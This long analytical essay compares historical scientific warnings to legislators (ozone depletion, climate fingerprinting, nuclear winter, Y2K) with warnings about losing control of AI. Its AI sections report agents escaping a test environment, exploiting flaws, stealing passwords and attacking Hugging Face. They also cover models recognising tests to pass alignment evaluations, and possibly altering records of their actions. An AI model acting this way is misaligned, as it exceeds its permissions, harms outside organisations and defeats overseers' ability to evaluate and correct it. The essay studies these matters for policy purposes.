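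Rowland had named the missing reaction in 1975, when someone asked him what could make the ozone loss worse. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is held in two harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. If these reacted, they would release chlorine in a form that attacks ozone. He and Molina mixed the two gases in 1976, but their measurement took five minutes, and a reaction that slow would not have mattered. In 1984 Rowland and Haruo Sato repeated the experiment with a faster instrument and found the chlorine nitrate gone within a second. When colleagues put this into a model, the predicted eventual ozone loss rose from 4 to 32 per cent. Nobody yet had evidence that the reaction took place in the stratosphere.

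### A hole that no model had predicted

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay since 1957. In the early 1980s Joseph Farman's team noticed that it was falling each spring. They suspected their instrument was faulty, partly because they had heard of no unusual readings from NASA's ozone satellite. In May 1985 Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that October ozone had dropped by about 30 per cent.

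The satellite had recorded the loss. Its software flagged very low values and set them aside for checking, and NASA's team hesitated because other readings from October 1983 looked normal. According to RealClimate, the team was confident enough by December 1984 to submit a summary for a conference to be held the following August, but Farman published first. Scientists at Japan's Syowa station had also measured unusually low ozone, in October 1982. According to WMO, nobody recognised the significance of these readings until the year after the scientists first reported them. Each group had good reason to doubt its readings for a while, because an unexpected signal looks much like an instrument fault.

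Douglass, Newman and Solomon (2014), in *The Antarctic ozone hole*, write that the loss was unexpected in its size, its date, its location and its season. The models had calculated reactions between gases, which destroy most ozone at about 40 km. Over Antarctica the ozone was vanishing at about half that height, in four steps:

1. In the winter darkness, strong winds circle the pole and isolate the air inside. Below about −80°C, thin clouds form in it.
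2. On the cloud particles, the two harmless compounds react: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃. The nitric acid stays in the particles, so less nitrogen is available to lock the chlorine up again.
3. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which attack ozone and form chlorine monoxide.
4. Rowland and Molina's original cycle now needs a free oxygen atom to release the chlorine, but the low sun produces hardly any. Instead, two molecules of chlorine monoxide combine into Cl₂O₂, which sunlight breaks up, freeing both chlorine atoms to start again.

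From late August this destroys 1 to 2 per cent of the ozone a day. By early October almost none remains at altitudes between 16 and 20 km.

### Chlorine or weather

The hole alone did not show that CFCs had caused it. Some meteorologists thought that changing winds had replaced ozone-rich air with ozone-poor air, an idea Rowland called "the tooth fairy theory". A ground expedition in 1986 detected chlorine monoxide over Antarctica but needed months to work out its altitude.

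In August 1987 a NASA research plane began flying from southern Chile over Antarctica. On 23 August scientists measured high levels of chlorine monoxide, a reactive form of chlorine, but almost normal ozone. On 16 September the chlorine monoxide was still there and two-thirds of the ozone had gone. Winds could have explained the low ozone, but not why so much reactive chlorine had appeared in the same air weeks earlier. Rowland recalled that the flights persuaded almost every scientist in the field that chlorine was destroying the ozone.

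Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the day of that second measurement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1984 | The academy's estimate of eventual loss reaches its lowest point, 2–4 per cent |
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention, which sets no limits on CFCs |
| May 1985 | Farman's team reports the Antarctic loss |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments agree in Montreal to halve CFC production; the plane finds two-thirds of the ozone gone |
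| 15 March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports losses over the northern hemisphere |
| June 1990 | Governments agree to end CFC production by 2000 |

The negotiators in Montreal knew about the ozone hole, but they did not know for certain what had caused it, and no one had established that ozone was being lost over populated countries. The treaty was therefore still a precaution, though a less speculative one than the spray-can ban. Firm proof came in time for the decision to end production altogether.

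The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists led by Robert Watson, reanalysed nearly all the existing measurements instead of just reviewing publications. After allowing for natural cycles, it found that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent from 1969 to 1986. The winter loss was 2.3 to 6.2 per cent, while models had predicted only 0.8 to 2.0 per cent. Statisticians had looked for such a loss for eleven years but missed it because they assumed it would be the same all year round. Neil Harris, a student of Rowland's, found it by comparing a long Swiss record month by month.

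The panel also rejected a claim, based on satellite data, that global ozone had been falling by about 1 per cent a year since 1979. Part of the instrument had deteriorated, and analysts had corrected for this badly. The true figure was 2 to 3 per cent over seven years, and a weakening sun accounted for some of that. The panel found that the evidence "strongly" indicated that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the loss in Antarctica, but said only that CFCs and other gases "may" have caused all or part of the loss in the north. DuPont called for a complete phase-out of CFCs nine days later.

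### What the hole confirmed

The Antarctic measurements confirmed the general claim that Rowland and Molina had taken to Congress, that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone in the stratosphere, but they did not confirm the projections. Witnesses had described a gradual worldwide loss of perhaps a tenth of the ozone over several decades. Instead, ozone over Antarctica fell by more than half for part of each year. This loss developed within about a decade, through reactions that no model had included by 1984.

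Ozone near 40 km is a better test of the original theory, because the theory predicted the greatest loss there. The panel found that ozone at that height had fallen since 1979 by 3 per cent in satellite data and 9 per cent in ground-based data, compared with a predicted 5 to 12 per cent. That is reasonable agreement given the errors in both measurements, though the prediction included the effect of a weaker sun. The projections for the middle of the 21st century can never be tested, because they assumed releases that governments have since stopped.

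The failure of the projections did not weaken the case for a ban. In 1988 legislators knew that CFCs could cause severe damage and that the best models could not predict where or when. That was arguably a stronger reason for a ban than a reliable forecast of a few per cent ozone loss. But models can also overestimate damage. If the reaction missing from these models had protected ozone, the warnings would have looked exaggerated.

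### What the dispute cost Rowland

Rowland's campaign harmed him mainly by reducing his influence. He told the Los Angeles Times that government and industry panels had rarely invited him after 1978, and organisers of professional meetings sometimes asked him to speak and then quietly withdrew the invitation. Industry officials followed him to talks and asked hostile questions. In 1977 the president of an aerosol company suggested that the KGB was orchestrating the criticism of CFCs. An EPA official said that people had pressed the agency to leave Rowland out of meetings or bring in an industry scientist to counter him.

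Measured damage did not immediately end the questioning of Rowland's objectivity. Nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel, on which Rowland had served, reported its findings, a television news programme dropped him from a discussion of ozone. DuPont's spokesman had complained about the choice of guests and proposed Watson, the panel's chairman, as a "true, objective scientist".

Rowland kept his scientific standing. The National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1978, he continued to win prizes, and in 1988 he was managing $800,000 in federal grants. Kevin Fay, the CFC industry's lobbyist, argued that advocacy can bias a scientist's judgement, and that colleagues guard their neutrality above all. That worry is legitimate, but Rowland publicly reported a flaw in his own calculations in 1976, which is hard to reconcile with biased judgement.

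### The fingerprint of warming

Climate scientists could not directly observe greenhouse gases causing the past century's warming, so they looked for a fingerprint, a pattern of change that one cause produces and others do not. One example, which Hansen had mentioned in 1988, is the stratosphere cooling while the ground warms. The stratosphere cools because carbon dioxide there mainly radiates heat to space. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated this cooling in 1967, long before satellites could observe it.

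The usual method treats the observed temperatures as a sum of patterns from computer models:

observed change = a × greenhouse pattern + b × solar pattern + c × volcanic pattern + natural variation

Statisticians then estimate a, b and c. If the plausible range for a excludes zero, they have detected the greenhouse pattern. Scientists can attribute the change to greenhouse gases if the range also includes 1, meaning the pattern is about as strong as the models predict, and the other causes cannot explain the change. The method depends on a good estimate of natural variation, which also comes largely from models. If the models underestimate that variation, scientists are more likely to detect a pattern that isn't there.

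Ozone loss complicated the search for a human fingerprint in atmospheric temperatures. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so destroying it cools the air there, as adding carbon dioxide does. CFCs caused much of the cooling in the lower stratosphere, while carbon dioxide accounts for more of the cooling higher up. In 2023 Benjamin Santer and colleagues added temperatures from altitudes of 25 to 50 km to the comparison, and the human fingerprint stood out about five times as clearly.

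In 1995 the IPCC first concluded that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". By then modellers had included sulphate particles, which reflect sunlight and had held back warming over industrial regions, and the simulated patterns matched the real ones better. With a longer record and better estimates of natural variation, the IPCC attributed the warming to greenhouse gases more firmly from 2001 on. Stephen Schneider's guess of a decade or two was about right. Hansen was right about the warming and its cause before his colleagues could show it. Theory had predicted the pattern that convinced them, but it had not predicted the ozone hole.

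### What would count as a fingerprint for AI?

A comparable signal for AI would be behaviour that the theory of loss of control predicted and that would be unlikely under other explanations. One such prediction, known as instrumental convergence, is that agents will seek resources and resist being switched off. A witness told Canadian MPs that this behaviour was theoretical ten years ago but is now starting to appear, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. A single case proves little, since a bug or a badly worded instruction could produce it. The evidence would be more convincing if the behaviour appeared in systems from different companies, without anyone prompting it, and became more common as the systems became more capable.

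The Hugging Face incident fits part of this pattern. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes how OpenAI's agents left their test environment, exploited previously unknown software flaws to cross the company's network until they reached a computer with internet access, and attacked Hugging Face with stolen passwords and further flaws. The agents roamed the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). Nobody had told them to collect passwords or network access, but they did so because it helped them pursue another goal, as the theory predicts.

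It is less clear what that something else was. CNAS says the agents wanted the answers to their test, while Soham Mehta said they wanted to know how OpenAI was scoring them. Either way, they may have been after a high score, which is close to what their developers had trained them to get. They would then have been pursuing a familiar goal by forbidden means, not a new goal. Kokotajlo told senators that the agents knew their actions were outside their assigned tasks. That supports his claim that AI systems sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them and hide it, at least if an intermediate goal such as breaking into a company counts. Anthropic's models also breached outside organisations in 2026, but those cases are weaker evidence because they happened in tests that people had misconfigured.

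None of this settles the larger claims. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, described a decade of research on how to prevent that. In July 2026 people lost control of some agents for a few days and then regained it. Bourgon and Russell might have expected that at this stage, but so might someone who thinks AI failures will stay clumsy and containable. The episode therefore does little to decide between the two views. Extinction would require several further steps that nobody has observed.

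Legislators can easily treat an incident as evidence of other dangers. At a hearing soon after the disclosure, Senator Maria Cantwell went straight from the break-in to AI-designed viruses and toxins, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The incident is evidence about agents and computer security, not about whether AI can help someone make a pathogen.

### When the system recognises the test

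Kokotajlo expects good test results to soon give evaluators almost no information, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently undergone alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that one model in five is misaligned and that well-aligned models pass a test 99 per cent of the time. If misaligned models recognise the test and pass it 90 per cent of the time, the probability that a model which passes is misaligned is

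(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 19 per cent

| Misaligned models | Pass rate | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not recognise the test | 20% | 5% | 95% |
| Recognise the test | 90% | 19% | 71% |

A pass then barely changes the initial 20 per cent, while a failure is still alarming. Kokotajlo can therefore distrust good results and take the Hugging Face incident seriously without contradiction. But he can't treat good results as worthless and bad ones as informative, because if misaligned models passed exactly as often as aligned ones, a failure wouldn't be evidence of misalignment either.

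Evaluators can make it harder for a model to recognise a test, or make recognition less useful to it. They can build tests from real work and monitor models in ordinary use, so that a model that cannot tell the two apart has to behave well in both. They can also interfere with recognition directly. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity that seemed to represent Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Anthropic reported that misbehaviour became somewhat more common but was generally no worse than in earlier models. Models can also misbehave even when they recognise a test, as the agents in July did while trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them.

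This reply works for situations that testers can imitate. No tester can give a model a convincing and real opportunity to escape human control for good, and that is the situation Kokotajlo worries about. His other two reasons also count against the reply. Researchers are finding it harder to follow models' written reasoning, and models that are good at hacking may be able to alter the records of what they did.

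### A signal that comes too late

Scientists discovered the ozone hole too late to prevent it, but early enough to prevent large ozone losses over the rest of the world. Air takes five to seven years to travel from the tropics to the lower stratosphere over Antarctica, so the hole that Farman reported came from CFCs released years before. Because CFCs last so long, the hole will keep returning until after the middle of this century.

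This was partly luck, because industry had built its refrigerants around chlorine instead of bromine. Bromine destroys ozone about 60 times as efficiently, according to Douglass and colleagues. Paul Crutzen pointed out in his Nobel lecture that if industry had used bromine, there could have been an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before anyone knew how to look for the cause.

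With AI, the delay between cause and harm could be much shorter. People can switch off a computer faster than the atmosphere can get rid of CFCs, but only if they know which computer and still control it. CFCs also break down at a known rate, whereas a model that has copied itself onto outside machines may stay there. One useful early measurement would be how long agents act without authorisation before anyone notices, compared with how much they could do in that time. If companies shortened that interval faster than their systems improved, Kokotajlo's fear of noticing too late would become less plausible. However, the figure would cover only discovered incidents, and he is most worried about undiscovered ones.

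## A forecast revised after testimony: nuclear winter

Measurements eventually showed who had been right about CFCs and global warming, but nobody can test a forecast of nuclear winter without fighting a nuclear war. Scientists have instead revised the forecast with better models for more than forty years, and they still disagree about how severe the cooling would be. The first published forecasts probably overstated the cooling, but that does not settle whether the danger was real or whether telling Congress about it changed anything.

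### From burning cities to failed harvests

In 1982 Paul Crutzen, who later shared the Nobel prize with Rowland and Molina, and John Birks described how smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could darken the sky. The damage would happen in five steps. In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) explain how uncertain the early steps remain.

1. Explosions set cities on fire. How much burns depends on the weather, the terrain and the amount of fuel, which is hard to measure. Several studies estimate the fuel from population density and assume that each bomb burns 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima.
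2. The fires give off soot, dark carbon particles that absorb sunlight. The share of the fuel that turns into soot varies with the material and the intensity of the fire.
3. Hot air lifts the soot. If many fires merge into a firestorm, with winds blowing inward from every side, the smoke may reach the stratosphere. Rain removes much of the smoke lower down, but the stratosphere has no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Sunlight also heats the soot, which makes it rise further.
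4. The soot spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight. Land cools quickly and rainfall declines.
5. Crops fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

A single uncertain step can change the outcome completely. In December 1984 Knox (1984), in *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*, sent colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, the summary of a National Research Council report on the subject. The council's committee assumed that three-quarters of the fuel in the affected parts of cities would burn and that rain would quickly remove half the smoke. Limited data suggested that between 1 and 6 per cent of the burned material would become smoke. For every 100 kg of fuel, the smoke left in the air would therefore weigh between

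100 × 0.75 × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.4 kg and 100 × 0.75 × 0.06 × 0.5 ≈ 2.3 kg

The share of direct sunlight that gets through smoke is roughly e^(−τ), where τ, the optical depth, is proportional to the amount of smoke overhead. If the lower figure gives an optical depth of 0.5, the higher one gives 3. In the first case 61 per cent of direct sunlight reaches the ground, and in the second only 5 per cent. Joyce Penner of Livermore likewise wrote in *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986) that published estimates of the smoke allowed either fairly minor or massive effects on the climate.

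### What Sagan told Congress

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, whose initials gave their study the name TTAPS, adapted models of volcanic eruptions to nuclear war. In *Nuclear winter*, published in *Science* on 23 December 1983, they calculated that in many scenarios a war of several thousand megatons could cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. In a companion paper, Sagan and a group of biologists wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

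Sagan described nuclear winter in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, on 30 October, the eve of a conference in Washington. The public and most scientists could not read the calculations until almost two months later. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) called this a media campaign and accused the idea's promoters of using it to push for a nuclear freeze and unilateral disarmament. But Sagan had not avoided expert criticism, since about a hundred scientists had discussed the work at a closed meeting in the April before the article appeared.

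In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) put the threshold for a climatic disaster very roughly at 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads. The superpowers then had about 18,000 and would have had to scrap about nine-tenths of them to be safe. He relied partly on a TTAPS case in which 100 megatons, all aimed at cities, caused nearly as much cooling as 5,000 megatons in a general war. City centres hold so much fuel that the choice of targets matters more than the size of the bombs. This is also a problem for the threshold, because a country with few warheads left might aim all of them at cities.

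Sagan testified about nuclear winter to a House subcommittee on 12 September 1984, alongside Soviet scientists, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould and Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb. Witnesses compared the possible effects of nuclear war to the disruption that ended the age of the dinosaurs, according to the US House of Representatives' *Climatic, biological, and strategic effects of nuclear war* (1984). The month before, Teller had argued in *Nature* that rain might wash out much of the smoke, and that scientists should not use such a speculative theory to call for particular policies.

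Congress had ordered the Department of Defense to report on nuclear winter and its strategic implications by 1 March 1985. The department accepted that severe cooling was possible but saw no reason to change its policy. Sagan told a joint House hearing on 14 March that he would give the report a D, or at best a C minus, because it ignored food production and society. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, replied that he had not heard "a word of science" from Sagan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*. Perle argued that a strong deterrent was the best way to prevent nuclear winter. He also rejected Sagan's proposal for a joint American and Soviet research team, saying that Soviet scientists let politics taint their findings.

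Perle could hold this position without disputing any of Sagan's temperature estimates. If a nuclear war would be worse than people had thought, there is more reason to make war both less likely and less destructive. Sagan thought deep cuts in nuclear arsenals would make a war less destructive, while Perle feared they would make one more likely.

### Forty years of revisions

The National Research Council committee studied a war of 6,500 megatons, about half the world's arsenal. It said that it could not confidently endorse any specific number but that severe long-term effects on the climate could occur. Some reviewers had wanted it to say only that nobody could yet calculate the effects. The committee refused, partly because so many lives might be at stake and partly because people might mistake a report without conclusions for a refutation. Turco and Toon were on the committee, so its study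 was not a fully independent check on TTAPS. Knox was relieved that the report was as good as it was, but thought it had played down the uncertainty about smoke from forest and city fires.

*Nuclear winter reappraised*, by Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider (1986), is the best-known revision. TTAPS had modelled a single column of air, with no winds and no oceans to keep the land warm. Thompson and Schneider used a three-dimensional model with both and found cooling more like autumn than winter. They wrote that the original "global apocalyptic conclusions" now had a vanishingly low probability, though they still thought the effects could ruin harvests. In 1990 the TTAPS group itself lowered its estimate to an average summer cooling of roughly 10 to 20°C over land in the northern middle latitudes.

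In January 1991, as war began over Kuwait, Sagan and Turco warned that smoke from burning oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of South Asia. Fred Singer, who would dispute the science of ozone before the House in 1995, debated Sagan on the television programme *Nightline* and predicted that rain would remove the smoke within days. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The sky near the fires turned black at noon and the Persian Gulf cooled by several degrees, but little smoke reached the stratosphere and Asia's harvests were not harmed. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

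Singer was right about Kuwait, but the fires were a poor test of nuclear winter. The wells burned separately and gave off a few thousand tonnes of soot a day, whereas modellers of a large nuclear war assume up to 150 million tonnes within days or weeks. Once soot gets high enough, the sun can heat it and make it rise further, as in 2017, when smoke from forest fires in British Columbia climbed from 12 to 23 km in two months.

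This lifting is also why later models show longer winters. In 2007 Alan Robock and two colleagues simulated a large war with a modern climate model that included the upper stratosphere, where soot lasted for years. In 2014 Michael Mills and his colleagues calculated that a war between India and Pakistan would cool the whole planet, but in 2018 Jon Reisner's group at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, found that such a war would have only modest effects.

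| Study | War | Calculated cooling |
|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | US–Soviet | Land at about −20°C after a month, below normal for 300 days |
| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | US–Soviet | Northern land roughly 10–15°C below normal in summer, for weeks |
| Robock's group, 2007 | US–Russian | World 7–8°C below normal for years, still 4°C below after a decade |
| Mills's group, 2014 | India–Pakistan | World 1.1°C below normal in the first year, 1.6°C after five |
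| Reisner's group, 2018 | India–Pakistan | Modest changes for a few years, no nuclear winter |

The rows measure different things. The −25°C of 1983 was a temperature on land, while Robock's single-digit cooling is a drop averaged over the whole planet, including the oceans. A critical blog post, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), contrasts the two figures. In Robock's simulation, summers in much of North America were more than 20°C colder than normal. The 1983 figure was therefore too extreme for the average continent, but by less than the blog post implies. TTAPS also underestimated how long the cold might last.

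Mills and Reisner assumed the same war and used the same climate model, but they disagreed about how much smoke would rise high enough to last. Robock and two co-authors replied that Reisner's fire was not typical of dense South Asian cities, and that real cities might hold more fuel and produce firestorms. A third group, at Livermore, then found more cooling than Reisner had, but for a shorter time than Mills had. Reisner's result is also little guide to a large war, which would burn many more cities. Robock's 2007 simulation covered a large war but took the amount of soot as given, so it improved the later steps of the forecast without reducing the uncertainty about the fires.

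Congress asked for another review in 2021, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the cooling. It found that fires and their emissions were still among the least certain steps, as Knox had complained in 1984. It also noted that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. Suppose that four quantities, such as the fuel and the share of it that becomes soot, could each be off by a factor of two in either direction. If all four err in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 2⁴ = 16. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the typical error is a factor of about 2^√4 = 4.

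Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, which no longer matches the world's arsenals. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases. Most models of a large war still produce cooling severe enough to threaten food supplies, and the main dispute is about smaller wars.

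### Did the testimony change policy?

The testimony had little visible effect on American nuclear policy, and neither it nor the government activity that followed reduced the number of warheads. Congress got its report, and the Pentagon requested $2.5 million for research on nuclear winter, a sum that caused concern at the March 1985 hearing, according to the US House of Representatives' *Nuclear winter* (1985). The Senate Armed Services Committee held two days of hearings that October. In March 1986 Congress's auditors reviewed the subject in GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986), whose subtitle mentions the uncertainties.

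President Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in a newspaper interview in February 1985, comparing it to the cold summer that followed a volcanic eruption. But he had disliked nuclear weapons long before he heard of nuclear winter, and his administration used the danger to argue for missile defence.

The best evidence of an effect comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who told an interviewer in 2000 that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. He was in a position to know, but he said this nine years after leaving office, and the cost of the arms race had given him another strong reason to end it. In 1985 the Pentagon complained that Soviet officials repeated American findings and used them for propaganda. Those officials may have been indifferent to the danger, but they could also have believed in it while exploiting it. Soviet stockpiles grew until about 1986,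 and the deepest cuts came as the Cold War ended. The models may have strengthened Gorbachev's resolve, but the timing does not show that they caused the cuts.

### Credibility and delay

Sagan's critics concluded that early publicity had discredited the science. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. The climate scientist Kerry Emanuel wrote in 1986 that the subject was notorious for its "lack of scientific integrity". That November, Seitz (1986) declared the theory dead in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*. He opened with Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than other claims.

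It is harder to show that lost credibility ended the research. Scouras and colleagues attribute the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, and to a lesser extent to impractical policy proposals and the mixing of science with politics. But their count shows that publications had already fallen to one or two a year by 1987, before the Cold War ended. The secondary causes may therefore have mattered more than they suggest, though researchers may also have done most of what the computers of the time allowed.

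The case for testifying early is that better models took too long. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided about smoke from burning cities. Had witnesses waited for agreement, Congress would have gone through the last years of the Cold War without hearing that a nuclear war could starve countries that no bomb had hit.

Sagan could have avoided much of the damage without waiting. The National Research Council committee warned of a serious danger almost as early as he did, but it gave a range for each step and declined to vouch for any one temperature. Sagan's threshold was the least reliable part of his case because it depended on every uncertain step, yet he gave it the most weight in his political argument.

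### AI warnings with several uncertain steps

Witnesses who warn of losing control of AI also rely on a chain of steps. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set one out in 2021. He estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible | 65% |
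| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a dangerous version that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5 per cent

Raising each of the first five estimates by ten percentage points gives 12 per cent, and lowering them by ten gives about 2 per cent. Few people could say whether their estimate for any one step should be 40 or 50 per cent, so the total is only a rough guide. Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10 per cent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that people who split an event into many steps are tempted to give each one a moderate probability, which makes the product too small.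 A chain of steps also leaves out any other route to the same disaster.

There is no past loss of control to check such a number against. Scientists studying nuclear winter at least have volcanoes, wildfires and Hiroshima, each of which tests part of their chain of reasoning. The Hugging Face incident likewise bears on only the fourth of Carlsmith's steps. The Kuwait oil fires show the danger of treating an event as a test of more than it can show. If an AI witness predicts that the next rogue agent will cause a catastrophe and it only disrupts one company for a week, legislators may dismiss the whole chain of reasoning. The witness would do better to say beforehand which step the incident would test.

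Committees could also ask witnesses who disagree to give separate estimates for the same steps. Mills and Reisner reached opposite conclusions, but they modelled the same war with the same climate model, so anyone could see that they disagreed about the smoke. Two AI witnesses who put the probability of catastrophe at 1 per cent and 50 per cent may likewise agree about most of the steps. A senator who knew which step divided them could ask what evidence would change either witness's mind.

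## Warnings that change the outcome: Y2K and the epidemic models of 2020

Unlike predictions of nuclear winter, warnings about the Year 2000 problem could be tested on a known date. That date passed with little disruption, but people still disagree about whether the warnings were right. Companies and governments had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, so the repairs may have worked, or there may have been little to repair.

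When precautions prevent the harm, the warning looks exaggerated, which is known as the preparedness paradox. A forecast can turn out wrong because people believed it and acted on it. The amount of damage that occurred is therefore weak evidence of whether the forecaster was right. It is more useful to compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the precautions.

Suppose an engineer warns that a river will flood 500 homes unless the town raises its levee. The town raises it, and 20 homes flood. If a gauge shows that the river rose high enough to flood 450 homes behind the old levee, the forecast was about 11 per cent too high and the work saved

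450 − 20 = 430 homes

If the gauge reading shows that the old levee would have let in only enough water to flood 30 homes, the forecast was nearly 17 times too high and raising the levee saved 10. Since 20 homes flooded in both cases, we can tell them apart only by the gauge reading, which raising the levee did not change.

### What the Senate heard about Y2K

Computer memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers stored years as two digits. They expected their programs to be replaced long before 2000, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem in its first report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Many of the programs were still running in the late 1990s. A pension program that works out the age of someone born in 1935 by subtraction gets the right answer in 1999 and nonsense a year later:

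99 − 35 = 64, but 00 − 35 = −35

Programmers could store all four digits of the year, or tell the program to read low numbers as years in the 2000s, such as 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. Either repair was simple, but finding every date in millions of lines of code and then testing the result was expensive. Engineers also worried about chips embedded in machinery, which were harder to inspect.

The Senate voted unanimously on 2 April 1998 to create the Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, chaired it, and Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, was vice-chairman. The committee had no power to write legislation, but it held 35 hearings and sent hundreds of letters to companies and agencies. Bennett also introduced the Senate bill that became a law limiting companies' liability for what they disclosed in good faith about their Y2K problems.

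The best-known economic forecast came from Edward Yardeni, an investment bank's chief economist, whom the committee cited in its first report. Yardeni (1998), in *Y2K Book*, put the odds of a severe global recession at 60 per cent. He thought it could last at least a year and shrink the American economy by at least 4 per cent. He admitted there was "nothing scientific" about the figure, which he gave to show how worried he was. At a conference that spring, he compared the likely recession to the one that followed the 1973 oil shock, according to Route Fifty's *2000 could cause recession, experts say* (1998).

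Others were calmer, including John Koskinen, who ran the White House's Y2K council. He said the consensus among economists was that Y2K would cut American output by 0.2 or 0.3 per cent and not cause a recession (Everything Zoomer's *U.S. expert nixes Y2K recession*). Australia's Treasury pointed out that firms knew exactly when the problem would occur and could plan around it. It considered a loss of confidence the greatest immediate threat (The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*).

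FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Bennett as saying in June 1998 that he didn't know whether Y2K would be "a bump in the road" or set off a worldwide recession. By February 1999 his committee expected only a bump for Americans. It thought the most serious effects would come abroad and was most worried about Russia's nuclear power stations and missiles, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

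The committee published its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), on 29 February 2000, the day it disbanded. The report put American spending on Y2K at about $100 billion, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government. Computers had failed in hundreds of places without causing serious disruption. Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, emergency telephone lines had trouble in several localities, and a spy satellite system worked less well for a time. Abroad, Hong Kong's futures exchange had an outage. The committee judged that the effort had been justified.

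The recession Yardeni forecast did not come, and the American economy grew by about 4 per cent in 2000. The preparedness paradox only partly excuses his forecast. He knew in March 1998 that repairs were under way and still thought a recession more likely than not, so he had already allowed for some of the repairs.

### Countries that prepared less

Large organisations in the United States repaired nearly everything that mattered, so their experience can't show what would have happened without the repairs. In *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that countries where people did almost nothing were unaffected, and he took this as clear evidence that others had overstated the risk. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he concluded that most of the spending had been unproductive or at least misdirected. He thought governments had been too quick to dismiss "fix on failure",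 which means waiting to see what breaks and then repairing it.

The low level of disruption abroad surprised the senators too. The committee suggested four reasons:

- Outsiders had known little about how far other countries relied on computers.
- Late starters had repaired a great deal in the last two months of 1999, using tools and lessons from countries that had begun earlier. Some had simply set their clocks back.
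- Multinational companies had fixed their own foreign plants and influenced the countries around them.
- Many operators had switched to manual control or kept extra staff on duty.

John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, conceded that Pentagon analysts might have assumed that the rest of the world used computers as American businesses did (Cult Education Institute's *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*). Bennett added that many people overseas had been too embarrassed to report their failures, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. His explanation is plausible, though it would be hard to hide the collapse of an electricity grid. 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had reported many there.

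These replies weaken Quiggin's comparison but don't show that the forecasts were right. A country with few computers is a poor guide to what unrepaired American computers would have done. Italy's quiet New Year also doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had paid to correct the programs, because an Italian firm could cheaply install a version that a supplier had already corrected for American customers. But if countries could repair so much in two months, the early starters may have spent more than they needed to, even though someone had to go first.

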